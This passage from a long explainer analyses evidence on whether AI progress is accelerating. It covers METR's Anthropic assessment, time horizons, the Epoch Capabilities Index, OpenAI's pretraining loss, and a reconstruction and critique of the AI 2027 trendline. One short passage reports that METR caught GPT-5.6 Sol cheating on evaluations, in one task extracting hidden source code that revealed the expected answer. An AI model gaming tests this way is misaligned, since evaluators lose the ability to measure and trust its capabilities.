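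Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. Anthropic had been improving relatively slowly before late 2025, so comparing it only with its own past makes the change look larger. METR also warned that Anthropic might have tuned its models too closely to the benchmarks. The evidence for a speedup at Anthropic is good, but it is weaker for the industry as a whole.

Taking the redacted evidence into account, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as during the earlier period, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

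A difference smaller than the margin of error can still matter for policy. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that report, but the errors are too large to distinguish this figure from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

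#### What caused the speedup

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The 80% figure was a subjective estimate with wide uncertainty. METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

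AI was still mostly helping people with research rather than doing it alone, and METR found that AI systems had not yet done major, high-impact training tasks on their own. A researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but that with AI they now tried many more ideas.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much help researchers would need for overall progress to become twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation treats AI progress as the product of training compute and software efficiency. If efficiency normally provides a share s of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve (1 + s) / s times as fast as before to double the overall pace. That is 3 times as fast if s is one half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds.

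Better software requires researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power stays the same, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimated four to nine times as much, then raised this to perhaps ten because finding ideas faster uses up the easy ones sooner.

In an informal October poll, Anthropic staff put their average speedup at about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but not strong support. Cotra's range is wide, and METR gave the poll little weight because staff answered quickly with emoji reactions. Todd also noted that software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

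If ideas keep getting harder to find, Cotra's argument implies that even a constant doubled pace requires more and more help from AI. AI's contribution could therefore be growing rapidly even if the AECI line has been straight since October 2025. If that contribution stopped growing, progress would slow again. Cotra expects it to compound, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. However, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

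### Whether Anthropic's line has a jump in it

The unreleased models are the best evidence against a one-off jump. METR dated each of them by when it became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which puts them on the same timeline as public releases. The public models alone could reasonably be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate. If that were the whole story, adding the newer internal models should have lowered the estimated speedup toward 1, but Mowshowitz notes that it rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

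A smaller jump could still account for part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with several trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the scores quite well. If the faster slope began ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to affect research, the ratio was 1.69. Both ratios are inside METR's interval, so allowing for a jump reduces the estimated speedup but doesn't remove it.

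The choice of model family changes the result in the other direction. Among recent Opus models alone, dprkay found a slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two slopes can't both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. Developers can train smaller models on the output of stronger ones, so the Opus models may have been catching up with Mythos Preview. dprkay thought this was only part of the explanation.

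METR's finding about compute doesn't settle whether there was a jump, because a company could keep increasing its training compute at the usual average rate while using an unusually large share of it on one model. dprkay raised this possibility and suggested that Mythos Preview might have been on the long-run compute trend while Opus 4.7 was below it. Outsiders can't check this without the redacted figures.

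nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of forum comments that began in 2024, offered a different explanation. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and OpenAI then set most of the records, so the frontier trend bent as well. Anthropic showed no such change at the time. Its own doubling came in late 2025, and the public ECI shows it too. On this account, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's change may be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving a year or more after OpenAI's.

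The lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, because some of Anthropic's gain would be progress that others had already made. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the current acceleration counts against it, though METR's reasons are redacted. If late reinforcement learning explains the speedup, Anthropic should continue at about its new rate until the method runs out of easy gains. If AI is instead speeding up AI research, the ratio should rise.

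The assessment is evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, but not that the rate is still rising. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently, which would be superexponential growth. But METR fits a single slope to the whole year since October 2025, and the score errors are too large to estimate a reliable slope for each half.

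### METR's time horizons in November 2026

METR's update of 20 November, which tested public models on a suite with longer tasks, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

That is much faster than METR's original seven months, but it isn't a further speedup. In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* had already estimated a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months, and METR's own January figure for models since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months. A large change in late 2025 should have noticeably shortened the average doubling time. For example, if horizons doubled every 3.5 months from January 2024 and every 1.75 months from November 2025, a single line fitted to evenly spaced releases up to November 2026 would have a doubling time of about 2.7 months.

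METR had changed its tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, and the small difference between 3.5 and 3.6 months isn't evidence of a slowdown either. A chart of public models also might not show a recent change at one company, since METR's Anthropic assessment relied on internal models. With those limits, the update points to fast exponential growth, with no sign that doubling times are still getting shorter.

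The update also covered tasks without a clear right answer. METR's staff found the AI-designed evaluations useless. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

These weaker results don't change the measured growth in software horizons, but they limit what we can conclude from it, because research needs judgment as well as code. A feedback loop could speed up the parts of AI research whose results can be checked and still be held back by the rest. Kinniment and colleagues present their results as evidence about capabilities relevant to AI research, so the contrast matters more here than in a forecast of programming alone.

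### The frontier slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The public ECI avoids the problem of looking at a single company. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose 90% faster in the roughly two years after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's time horizons show a 40% increase in slope, with the break in October 2024. These estimates differ in size and date, so even a speedup with years of data on both sides can't be measured or dated exactly.

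Many later models continued along the steeper line, so this was a lasting change of rate rather than a jump by one model. But it happened before AI could have contributed much to its own development. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves also did not settle whether progress kept speeding up afterwards.

Scores may have begun to depart from the line again in autumn 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would have reached about 168 by November 2026, when Fable 5.2 was released. The new model was therefore about 6 points, or five months, ahead.

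The frontier rose by 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, about 1.4 times the earlier rate. That happens to match METR's ratio for all developers, but the estimate is biased upward because the calculation ends on a record. Individual scores are also uncertain. For example, Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the gap between Fable 5.2 and the trend.

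As with Mythos Preview, a jump, a faster rate or continuing acceleration could each explain Fable 5.2's score. The ECI's steeper slope since 2024 is well established. A second change in 2026 is plausible, and the next few record-setting models should show whether the gap stays at 6 points or widens.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest slope ratio comes from pretraining loss, which is not a benchmark score. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

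*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model that had an even lower loss.

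Much of this ratio comes from how slow the earlier improvement was. The losses published in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Because that earlier slope is close to zero, dividing by it gives a large ratio even if the later improvement is modest.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the forum user gw, argued that the recovery has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research producing results at the same time. OpenAI could then have applied its accumulated ideas and unused computing capacity in several larger training runs. gw estimated that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a training run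 of the largest size. Outsiders think such a run takes three to four months.

gw presented this as the hypothesis to beat, not as established fact. It would greatly reduce the underlying change of pace. If the fall in loss is spread over the two stalled years as well as the nine months after the break, it averages about 0.06 a year, less than half the rate in METR's later segment. Progress would still have been faster than 0.022 a year, but that figure includes the stall itself and so is a poor estimate of OpenAI's normal pace.

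Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units called tokens, which can affect the loss if nobody corrects for it. OpenAI also acknowledged that its test sample was small. Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

Loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. Kaplan considers loss a useful guide to how strong a model will be after pretraining, but later training can add a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

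At OpenAI, reinforcement learning raised capability in 2024 while loss barely moved, and pretraining began improving quickly in 2026. Loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean that capability improved seven times faster, because pretraining is only one source of gains. Gains from pretraining may have replaced some of the gains from reinforcement learning as those became harder to extend, which would keep the overall index rising at about the same rate.

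METR's two-line fit gives strong evidence that OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026. It can't show whether the fall is still speeding up, because it assumes one constant rate after the break. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If AI is making pretraining research faster, loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster in models that OpenAI began developing after GPT-6.2 Astra.

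## Reconstructing the AI 2027 trendline

The evidence from 2026 can't show whether growth is still speeding up, so many people instead compare new models with a superexponential curve drawn in advance, usually the one in *AI 2027*. But the AI Futures Project has drawn that curve in three different ways, and the first version's value for the end of 2025 was roughly three times what the group had intended. People also confuse the curve with the story, with the simulation the group built to forecast dates, and with the dates its members expected.

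### What the chart shows

The chart plots 80% horizons on coding tasks. The newest real model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 15 minutes, although the first version of the chart mistakenly placed it at 30. Each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the one before. *AI 2027* states only one of the curve's values in words, which is that by March 2027 AI could do software tasks that take a skilled person years.

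The shrinking-doubling formula shows which assumptions lead to that value. Every curve in the table starts at 15 minutes on 1 April 2025, as in the group's simulation. Times are in working hours, so a month is 167 hours and a year is 2,000 hours.

| First doubling | Each later doubling | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of March 2027 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | Same length | 1.0 hour | 6.3 hours | 10 hours | Never |
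| 4.5 months | 10% shorter | 1.1 hours | 16 hours | 38 hours | January 2029 |
| 4.5 months | 15% shorter | 1.1 hours | 42 hours | 239 hours | October 2027 |
| 4 months | 15% shorter | 1.4 hours | 185 hours | 4,600 hours | June 2027 |

The second row uses the central settings of the group's documented simulation, without any allowance for AI speeding up research. It gives about one working week in March 2027. The last row gives 2.3 working years, which agrees with the text. *AI 2027* doesn't state the curve's first doubling time, but it gives four months for the trend since 2024, so the last row is probably close to what the authors had in mind. They later explained that the chart used 15% instead of 10% as a crude substitute for a separate term for AI speeding up research, which it lacked.

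Small differences in these settings have little effect at first. Shortening the first doubling from 4.5 months to 4 adds less than 20 minutes to the horizon at the end of 2025, but multiplies the value for March 2027 by 19. By then even the day matters, because the curve in the last row rises from about 1,200 hours to 4,600 during that month.

The original chart didn't follow this curve either. A forum commenter read its value for the end of 2025 as four hours, compared with 1.4 hours in the last row. In December 2025 the authors reported a programming mistake. Each doubling of the horizon, which is one step up the chart, should have taken 15% less time than the one before. The code instead applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the curve's height on the chart, so the curve climbed one step, then two more, then four more, each in less time than the one before.

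The formula in the code was

height = e^(0.395 · t^1.15)

where t is time and the height rises in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon. This expression is finite for every t, so the line that people argued about for most of 2025 never reached infinity. It resembled a double exponential more than a shrinking-doubling curve. Compared with the intended curve, it rose too fast in 2025 but ended up in a similar place at the start of 2027.

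The authors then replaced the line with a run from their simulation. They kept only the runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027 and picked the one closest to all the others. March 2027 was therefore a condition for choosing the curve, not a forecast from the simulation. The new line rises more slowly in 2025 than either earlier version, which changes how real models compare with the trendline. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that METR's 80% horizons were growing 1.04 times as fast as on a trajectory of this kind, but more slowly than on the original chart.

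The current chart also has trajectories for Kokotajlo's and Lifland's later median dates, so someone who compares a model with "the AI 2027 line" could use one of those by mistake.

### The simulation behind the chart

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the simulation, which estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. Using 5% of the company's computing power, such an AI could run 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Jurkovic works at METR, and three forecasters from the company FutureSearch contributed separate estimates.

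The simpler of two models extends METR's trend until it reaches the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Each run randomly draws a growth shape and a first doubling time, the latter from a range centred on 4.5 months with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gave superexponential growth, the kind shown on the chart, a 45% chance and Jurkovic gave it 40%, so neither thought it more likely than not. They gave exponential growth 45% and 50% respectively, and both left 10% for growth in which every doubling takes longer than the last.

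Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed far more about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months. Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought that real coding work needed a horizon of about six months, but that an AI would need a far longer horizon on METR's tasks because they were tidy and much easier. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that a software engineer spends only about 10 years of a career writing software, so an AI that reliably completed 10-year tasks would already be superhuman.

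The next table shows how long the model's central settings take to reach each threshold, again before AI speeds up research.

| | 1.5 months needed | 10 years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings from 15 minutes | 10 | 16.3 |
| Exponential | 45 months, December 2028 | 73 months, May 2031 |
| Superexponential | 29 months, September 2027 | 37 months, April 2028 |

The disagreement about the threshold moves the date by more than two years if growth is exponential, but by less than eight months if it is superexponential, because the later doublings take so little time. A forecaster who accepts superexponential growth can therefore be fairly confident about when a superhuman coder will arrive, even while very unsure what one requires.

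The simulation then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough. It also includes AI speeding up research, so even the "exponential" runs bend upward. With everything included, Lifland's median was August 2027, earlier than either date in the 10-year column, so the assumed speedup from AI mattered a great deal.

Lifland put more trust in a second model, called benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench's machine learning tasks, then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. With Lifland's estimates, its median forecast was December 2028.

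### How the story and the medians differ from the line

The story and the chart agree on March 2027, but the authors say they had mostly finished writing before METR published its horizon measurements. They wrote the plot one period at a time, scrapping the result and starting again, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The main text specifies how much OpenBrain's models speed up research, but not their time horizons. With Agent-3, OpenBrain's algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI.

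A real model could reach the line without the scenario coming true, for example if it did well on METR's tasks but poorly in a large, messy codebase. *AI 2027* acknowledges high uncertainty about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. If Jurkovic's figure of 1.5 months is right, such a coder could also arrive while horizons were still far below the line.

The authors' own expectations were later than both. These are the dates for a superhuman coder as of April 2025:

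| Source | Date |
|---|---|
| The story | March 2027 |
| Lifland's time horizon model | Median August 2027 |
| Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps model | Median December 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, all things considered | Median 2028 |
| Jurkovic, all things considered | Median 2028 |
| Lifland, all things considered | Median 2030 |
| FutureSearch, all things considered | Median 2033 |

The year in AI 2027's title was roughly the mode, or most likely single year. These forecasts have a long tail of later dates, since a superhuman coder might take decades but could hardly arrive before the forecast begins. Lifland's interval for the time horizon model ran from October 2025 to 2039. This tail makes the median later than the mode.

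The forum post *comments on ai 2027* called the scenario's title odd for this reason. It argued that if the median forecasts of 2028, 2030 and 2033 were right, events would discredit the warning just before people needed it. A reply pointed out that the 2028 median came from Jurkovic and the 2033 median from FutureSearch, neither of whom wrote the scenario. This only partly answers the objection, because Kokotajlo, who did write it, also had a median of 2028. A model that falls behind the trendline is evidence against the scenario's dates, but it may still be consistent with the later dates the scenario's authors expected.

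### Public models and internal models

The line describes public models, but the story's dates refer to OpenBrain's internal models. METR's data points are released models, and the group has confirmed that its simulated trajectories show horizons as outsiders see them. In the story, OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 at first and expects to keep Agent-3 in-house for the foreseeable future.

Lifland and Jurkovic assume that when a superhuman coder arrives, internal models will be about 1.2 months ahead of public ones, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. Their simulation subtracts this gap from the public date to get the internal date.

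The same lead in months changes the horizon by very different amounts at different dates. On the curve with a four-month first doubling and 15% shrinkage, a lead of 1.2 months raises the horizon by about 35% at the end of 2025 and multiplies it by about 13 at the end of March 2027. Plotting an internal model against the public line therefore makes little difference early on but can badly mislead later.

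### titotal's critique

titotal's critique of June 2025 deals with the simulation more than the story. Its main targets are the superexponential form, the reasons for choosing it and how well it fits the past. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding errors, and that December they answered at length.

titotal objected that every superexponential run used exactly 10% shrinkage, although the date depends heavily on that number and the write-up gave no good reason for it. Lifland had already conceded this in effect with a May 2025 update to the model, which followed suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, and gave the shrinkage a range of values. The update also let superexponential growth begin at longer horizons, not only at the start of a run. titotal welcomed the first change but saw no justification for the second. If growth stays exponential for years before becoming superexponential,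 the speedup in METR's recent data can't be evidence for that later change.

The original write-up gave four reasons for a superexponential. The authors withdrew one, about shrinking release delays, and agreed that another, the faster growth since 2024, was weak evidence. They stood by the claim that extending the time horizon gets easier as tasks get longer. They also made the infinite-horizon argument, which the write-up had mentioned but not endorsed, one of their two main reasons. They concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% probability, the opposite of what titotal wanted. The reply makes a better case that growth will eventually become superexponential. But neither argument shows that each doubling was already taking 10% less time than the last at a horizon of 15 minutes, as the superexponential runs assumed.

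titotal's most damaging test was to run the simulation backwards. It put the speed of algorithmic research in 2022 at about 0.6 times what it would have been with no AI help at all. This made no sense, because researchers can simply not use an unhelpful AI. It also contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that AI had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

This came from a bug in how the simulation interpolated between the current research speed, about 1.1 times the speed without AI, and the speed with a superhuman coder, 8.5 times. Lifland had meant the gain above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway along, the gain would be √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, for a speed of 1.87. The code instead applied exponential growth to the full speeds, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Because the model attributes only half of AI progress to algorithms, overall progress at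 the halfway point was about 2 times its normal rate when it should have been 1.4. Fixing the bug delayed the median date by nine months.

The fix also brought the superexponential's backward projection much closer to METR's data on past horizons, but it worsened the exponential's fit to the earliest three models. The authors admitted that the superexponential's good fit was largely luck, since they hadn't tested it before publishing. They also give little weight to models older than GPT-3.5, because METR measured those on a different kind of task.

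They gave mixed answers to titotal's other objections:

| Objection | Authors' answer |
|---|---|
| The starting horizon of 15 minutes has no margin of error | Plausible, but unlikely to change the result much |
| The "exponential" runs also speed up | Added a note that the label ignores AI's effect on research |
| The curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never enters the simulation | Clarified that forecasters set the date by judgment, informed by the fit |
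| In the second model, even exponential runs switch to a shorter doubling time | Agreed that the implementation was not ideal |
| The model has too many parameters for so few data points | Agreed that simpler is better, but wanted to include every factor that might matter |
| The presentation implies more rigour than the work has | Denied overclaiming, but added a disclaimer about intuitive judgment |

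titotal also criticised Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo for sharing the chart as evidence when new models landed near its line, because the line didn't come from the simulation. The authors agreed that they should have used a real run or labelled the curve more clearly. They added that the mistake had understated their case, since the same models would have looked further ahead of a real run. This is right about the direction of the error. It also weakens the opposite verdict on GPT-5, which a critic had reached by comparing it with the chart's inflated value for the end of 2025.

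Together, the corrections moved the median of Lifland's time horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Most of the delay came from the May update. The largest part, 13 months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. Another nine months came from fixing the bug, a correction due directly to titotal's critique. The forecasters considered a revision of this size normal for a young field. Still, the median moved by more than two years within eight months of publication, so the forecast can't support a precise date.

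### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

On 31 December 2025 the group published a successor, the AI Futures Model, which merges the two earlier models and drops RE-Bench. The time horizon now depends on effective compute instead of directly on the date. Effective compute rises with better algorithms as well as more chips.

One parameter, d, sets how much easier each doubling gets. If the first doubling needs effective compute to grow by τ factors of ten, the second needs dτ, the third d²τ, and the number of factors of ten for n doublings is

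τ(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Relative to effective compute, the horizon grows superexponentially when d is below one and exponentially when d equals one, in which case the total is nτ. The old model's 10% shrinkage corresponds to a d of 0.9. Lifland's median estimate for the new model was 0.92, and Lifland rejected 0.7 because it fitted the past poorly and seemed too aggressive.

Going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes about 16 doublings. The table gives how many orders of magnitude more effective compute these doublings would need, as a multiple of the number needed for the first doubling.

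| d | Factors of ten for 16 doublings, relative to the first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.92 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 |

Moving d from 0.92 to 1 raises the number of factors of ten by about three quarters, and it can have an even larger effect on the date. A forum commenter who set d to 1 found that the model didn't reach "automated coder", its milestone for full coding automation, until 2042. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's own median for full coding automation was in the early 2030s. The delay is so long partly because slower progress also postpones the help AI gives to research. Growth in computing power may also slow in the meantime.

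The new model handles the feedback from AI research more carefully than the old one, but its dates still depend on a number that nobody has measured, which Lifland set at 0.92 partly by intuition. When a commenter asked for a verdict on the model, titotal wanted to see it tested against data first, and noted that METR's plain exponential had held up better since publication than the superexponential in *AI 2027*.

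A later version reduces the dependence on d by adding two more ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One uses coding uplift, a measure of how much AI speeds up programming. The AI Futures Project considers the uplift needed for an automated coder much less uncertain than the time horizon needed, and expects an upward bend to matter far less for uplift. All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the group. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because the methods share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

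## Comparing one model release with the trendline

Claude Opus 4.5 was four months behind the AI 2027 trendline, judged by its 80% time horizon, which is the measure the trendline shows. Plotting its 50% horizon instead would wrongly put it more than five months ahead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave METR's figures as 27 minutes at 80% success and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, and used the 50% figure in its headline.

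A model's placement also depends on which version of the trendline is used. The placements below use the curve that matches the scenario's text, which has a horizon of 15 minutes on 1 April 2025. The first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 15% less time than the one before.

### From a time horizon to months ahead or behind

A model's horizon at an 80% success rate can be compared directly with the trendline. If only its 50% horizon is available, the line has to be raised to match. The line starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *How to game the METR plot* gives that model's 50% horizon as 59 minutes, or 3.9 times its 80% horizon. Multiplying the whole line by 3.9 gives a 50% version.

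This assumes that the ratio between the two horizons stays the same, but it was 5.5 for GPT-5 and 10.7 for Opus 4.5. As a result, recent models look better against the 50% line than against the 80% line. The scenario's chart uses the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon is better measured, so both comparisons are worth making.

The model should be plotted at its public release date, because the line describes public models. METR often publishes its measurement weeks later. It added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced the model, and plotting the result in May would make the model look a month further behind than it was. An unreleased model should be plotted at the date when the company would probably release it, which the scenario's forecasters estimate is about 1.2 months after internal use begins.

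To convert the vertical gap into months, find the date on which the line reaches the model's horizon:

t = 26.7 · (1 − (15 / h)^0.234)

Here h is the 80% horizon in minutes and t is the number of months after 1 April 2025. For a 50% horizon, 59 replaces 15. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes gives t = 3.4, or mid-July 2025. Anthropic released the model on 24 November, when t was 7.8, so it was 4.3 months behind the trendline.

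Both ends of the confidence interval also need to be converted to months ahead of or behind the trendline. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is half a month ahead of the 50% line, but its 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which corresponds to a range from 4.2 months behind the line to 5.8 months ahead.

ErnestScribbler considered a 2.3-fold systematic error in human times. Unless that error grew with task length, it would mostly cancel out in this comparison, because it would shift the new model and the trendline's starting point together.

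The last step is to ask how well each rival curve predicted the result. Measure the distance from the model's estimate to the curve in doublings, and divide it by the standard error σ:

z = log₂(h / h_curve) / σ

σ is roughly the distance, also in doublings, from the estimate to the end of the 95% interval on the curve's side, divided by 1.96. The curve's support is then e^(−z²/2), which is 1 if the curve passes through the estimate and about 0.15 if it only touches the end of the interval. Dividing one curve's support by another's shows how strongly the result favours the first.

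A model's gap from the trendline should be reported both in months and as a ratio of time horizons, because the same ratio amounts to fewer months as the line gets steeper. A model with half the line's horizon was four months behind in August 2025, but would be 1.3 months behind in November 2026 and only two weeks behind at the end of March 2027. If the frontier's 50% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's working week, it would be about 150 hours at the end of March 2027, against 18,000 on the line. The frontier would then be only five and a half months behind the line, despite a 120-fold shortfall in horizon.

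### Why one release seldom decides

Models are released at irregular intervals, and the size of the improvement varies from one to the next. Before METR had measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a forecaster polled Twitter followers, whose guesses averaged 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's first estimates were 14.5 and 6.5 hours. The followers had ranked the two models in the wrong order, and a reader who saw only one of the results would have concluded that progress was either well ahead of expectations or well behind them.

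A similar thing happened the previous autumn, when METR measured Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 113 minutes, below GPT-5's 137. One commenter in tdo's forum thread took this as a sign that growth was flattening into an S-curve, but acknowledged that it was a single data point. Another replied that Anthropic's models should be compared with Anthropic's earlier ones, and predicted from the usual ratio between Opus and Sonnet that an Opus 4.5 would about match GPT-5. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 within two months, and its horizon was more than twice GPT-5's.

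The best model may also not have been measured. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes about a thousand runs and at least one to two weeks. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 all still had no measured time horizon, so the chart couldn't show whether any of them was above the trendline.

In June, METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs with cheating, so it was of little use for placing the model on a trendline.

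If ten models come out in a year and each has a 5% chance of landing outside its 95% interval, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will, and that model will get most of the attention. A claim that a model has broken the trend is therefore more convincing if the person making it chose the model before seeing its score.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, four months after the scenario came out. β-redex, the commenter under tdo's post, called its 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the superexponential curve. The argument was as much about the months ahead as about GPT-5. The chart showed four hours at the end of the year, and β-redex expected GPT-5 to be the year's biggest release, so thought a later model was unlikely to have a horizon eight times as long. Getting from 25 minutes to four hours by New Year would actually have taken a 9.6-fold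 rise, or a doubling every six weeks.

Eli Lifland replied for the *AI 2027* authors and agreed that things seemed to be going more slowly than in the scenario. The curve on the chart was a simplified version of their model, as stated in the caption, but Lifland still thought it was reasonable to judge them by it.

Lifland argued in defence that the original simulation matched GPT-5 better than the chart did. GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the simulation's superexponential runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. This was true with or without a bug in how the simulation handled AI's effect on research, though fixing the bug made the match slightly worse. Lifland added that the May 2025 update of the model would probably have matched GPT-5 a little worse still.

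Brendan Halstead, who later co-wrote the group's November 2026 update, disputed the other premise. He guessed from GPT-5's price and speed that it was about the size of GPT-4.1, so OpenAI had probably trained it with less computing power than the largest models of the time. It was therefore unlikely to be the biggest release of the year.

The procedure gives these placements:

| Success rate | GPT-5 | 95% interval | Line on 7 August 2025 | Gap | Range of the gap |
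|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 minutes | 8 to 65 minutes | 31 minutes | 1.2 months behind | 8.4 behind to 3.6 ahead |
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 1 to 4.5 hours | 2 h 3 min | 0.6 months ahead | 4.1 behind to 3.8 ahead |

A six-minute gap at the 80% level is nearly meaningless, because nearly all of it falls in the range where Fithian found that task length barely affects difficulty.

GPT-5's result also barely distinguishes between the rival curves. An exponential that started at the same 15 minutes and doubled every seven months, METR's long-run pace, would have reached 23 minutes by GPT-5's release date. The support for this exponential is 0.99, compared with 0.90 for the superexponential line, so the result favours the exponential by only 1.1 to 1, which is too little to change anyone's view.

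The curve that β-redex was looking at did worse because it was drawn too high. A steady exponential rise from 15 minutes in April to four hours in December would have reached 55 minutes on GPT-5's release date. The published curve bent upward, so it would have been somewhat lower on that date and inside GPT-5's interval. If the curve started instead from 30 minutes, where the first chart had misplaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the upper limit would be 79 minutes, which is outside the interval. At most, GPT-5 was fairly strong evidence against a curve that its authors soon withdrew.

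That month, Ryan Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Greenblatt had thought that 50% horizons might reach eight hours by that point in 2025, because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. Instead, progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical average, and even that might have been a one-time bump from o3. This reasoning was better than a comparison with one trendline because it used the whole year's pace and several large training runs.

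Later models fit β-redex's prediction better than Greenblatt's. No model in 2025 came near an 80% horizon of four hours. Even Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes by METR's first estimate, 2.5 months behind the trendline used here.

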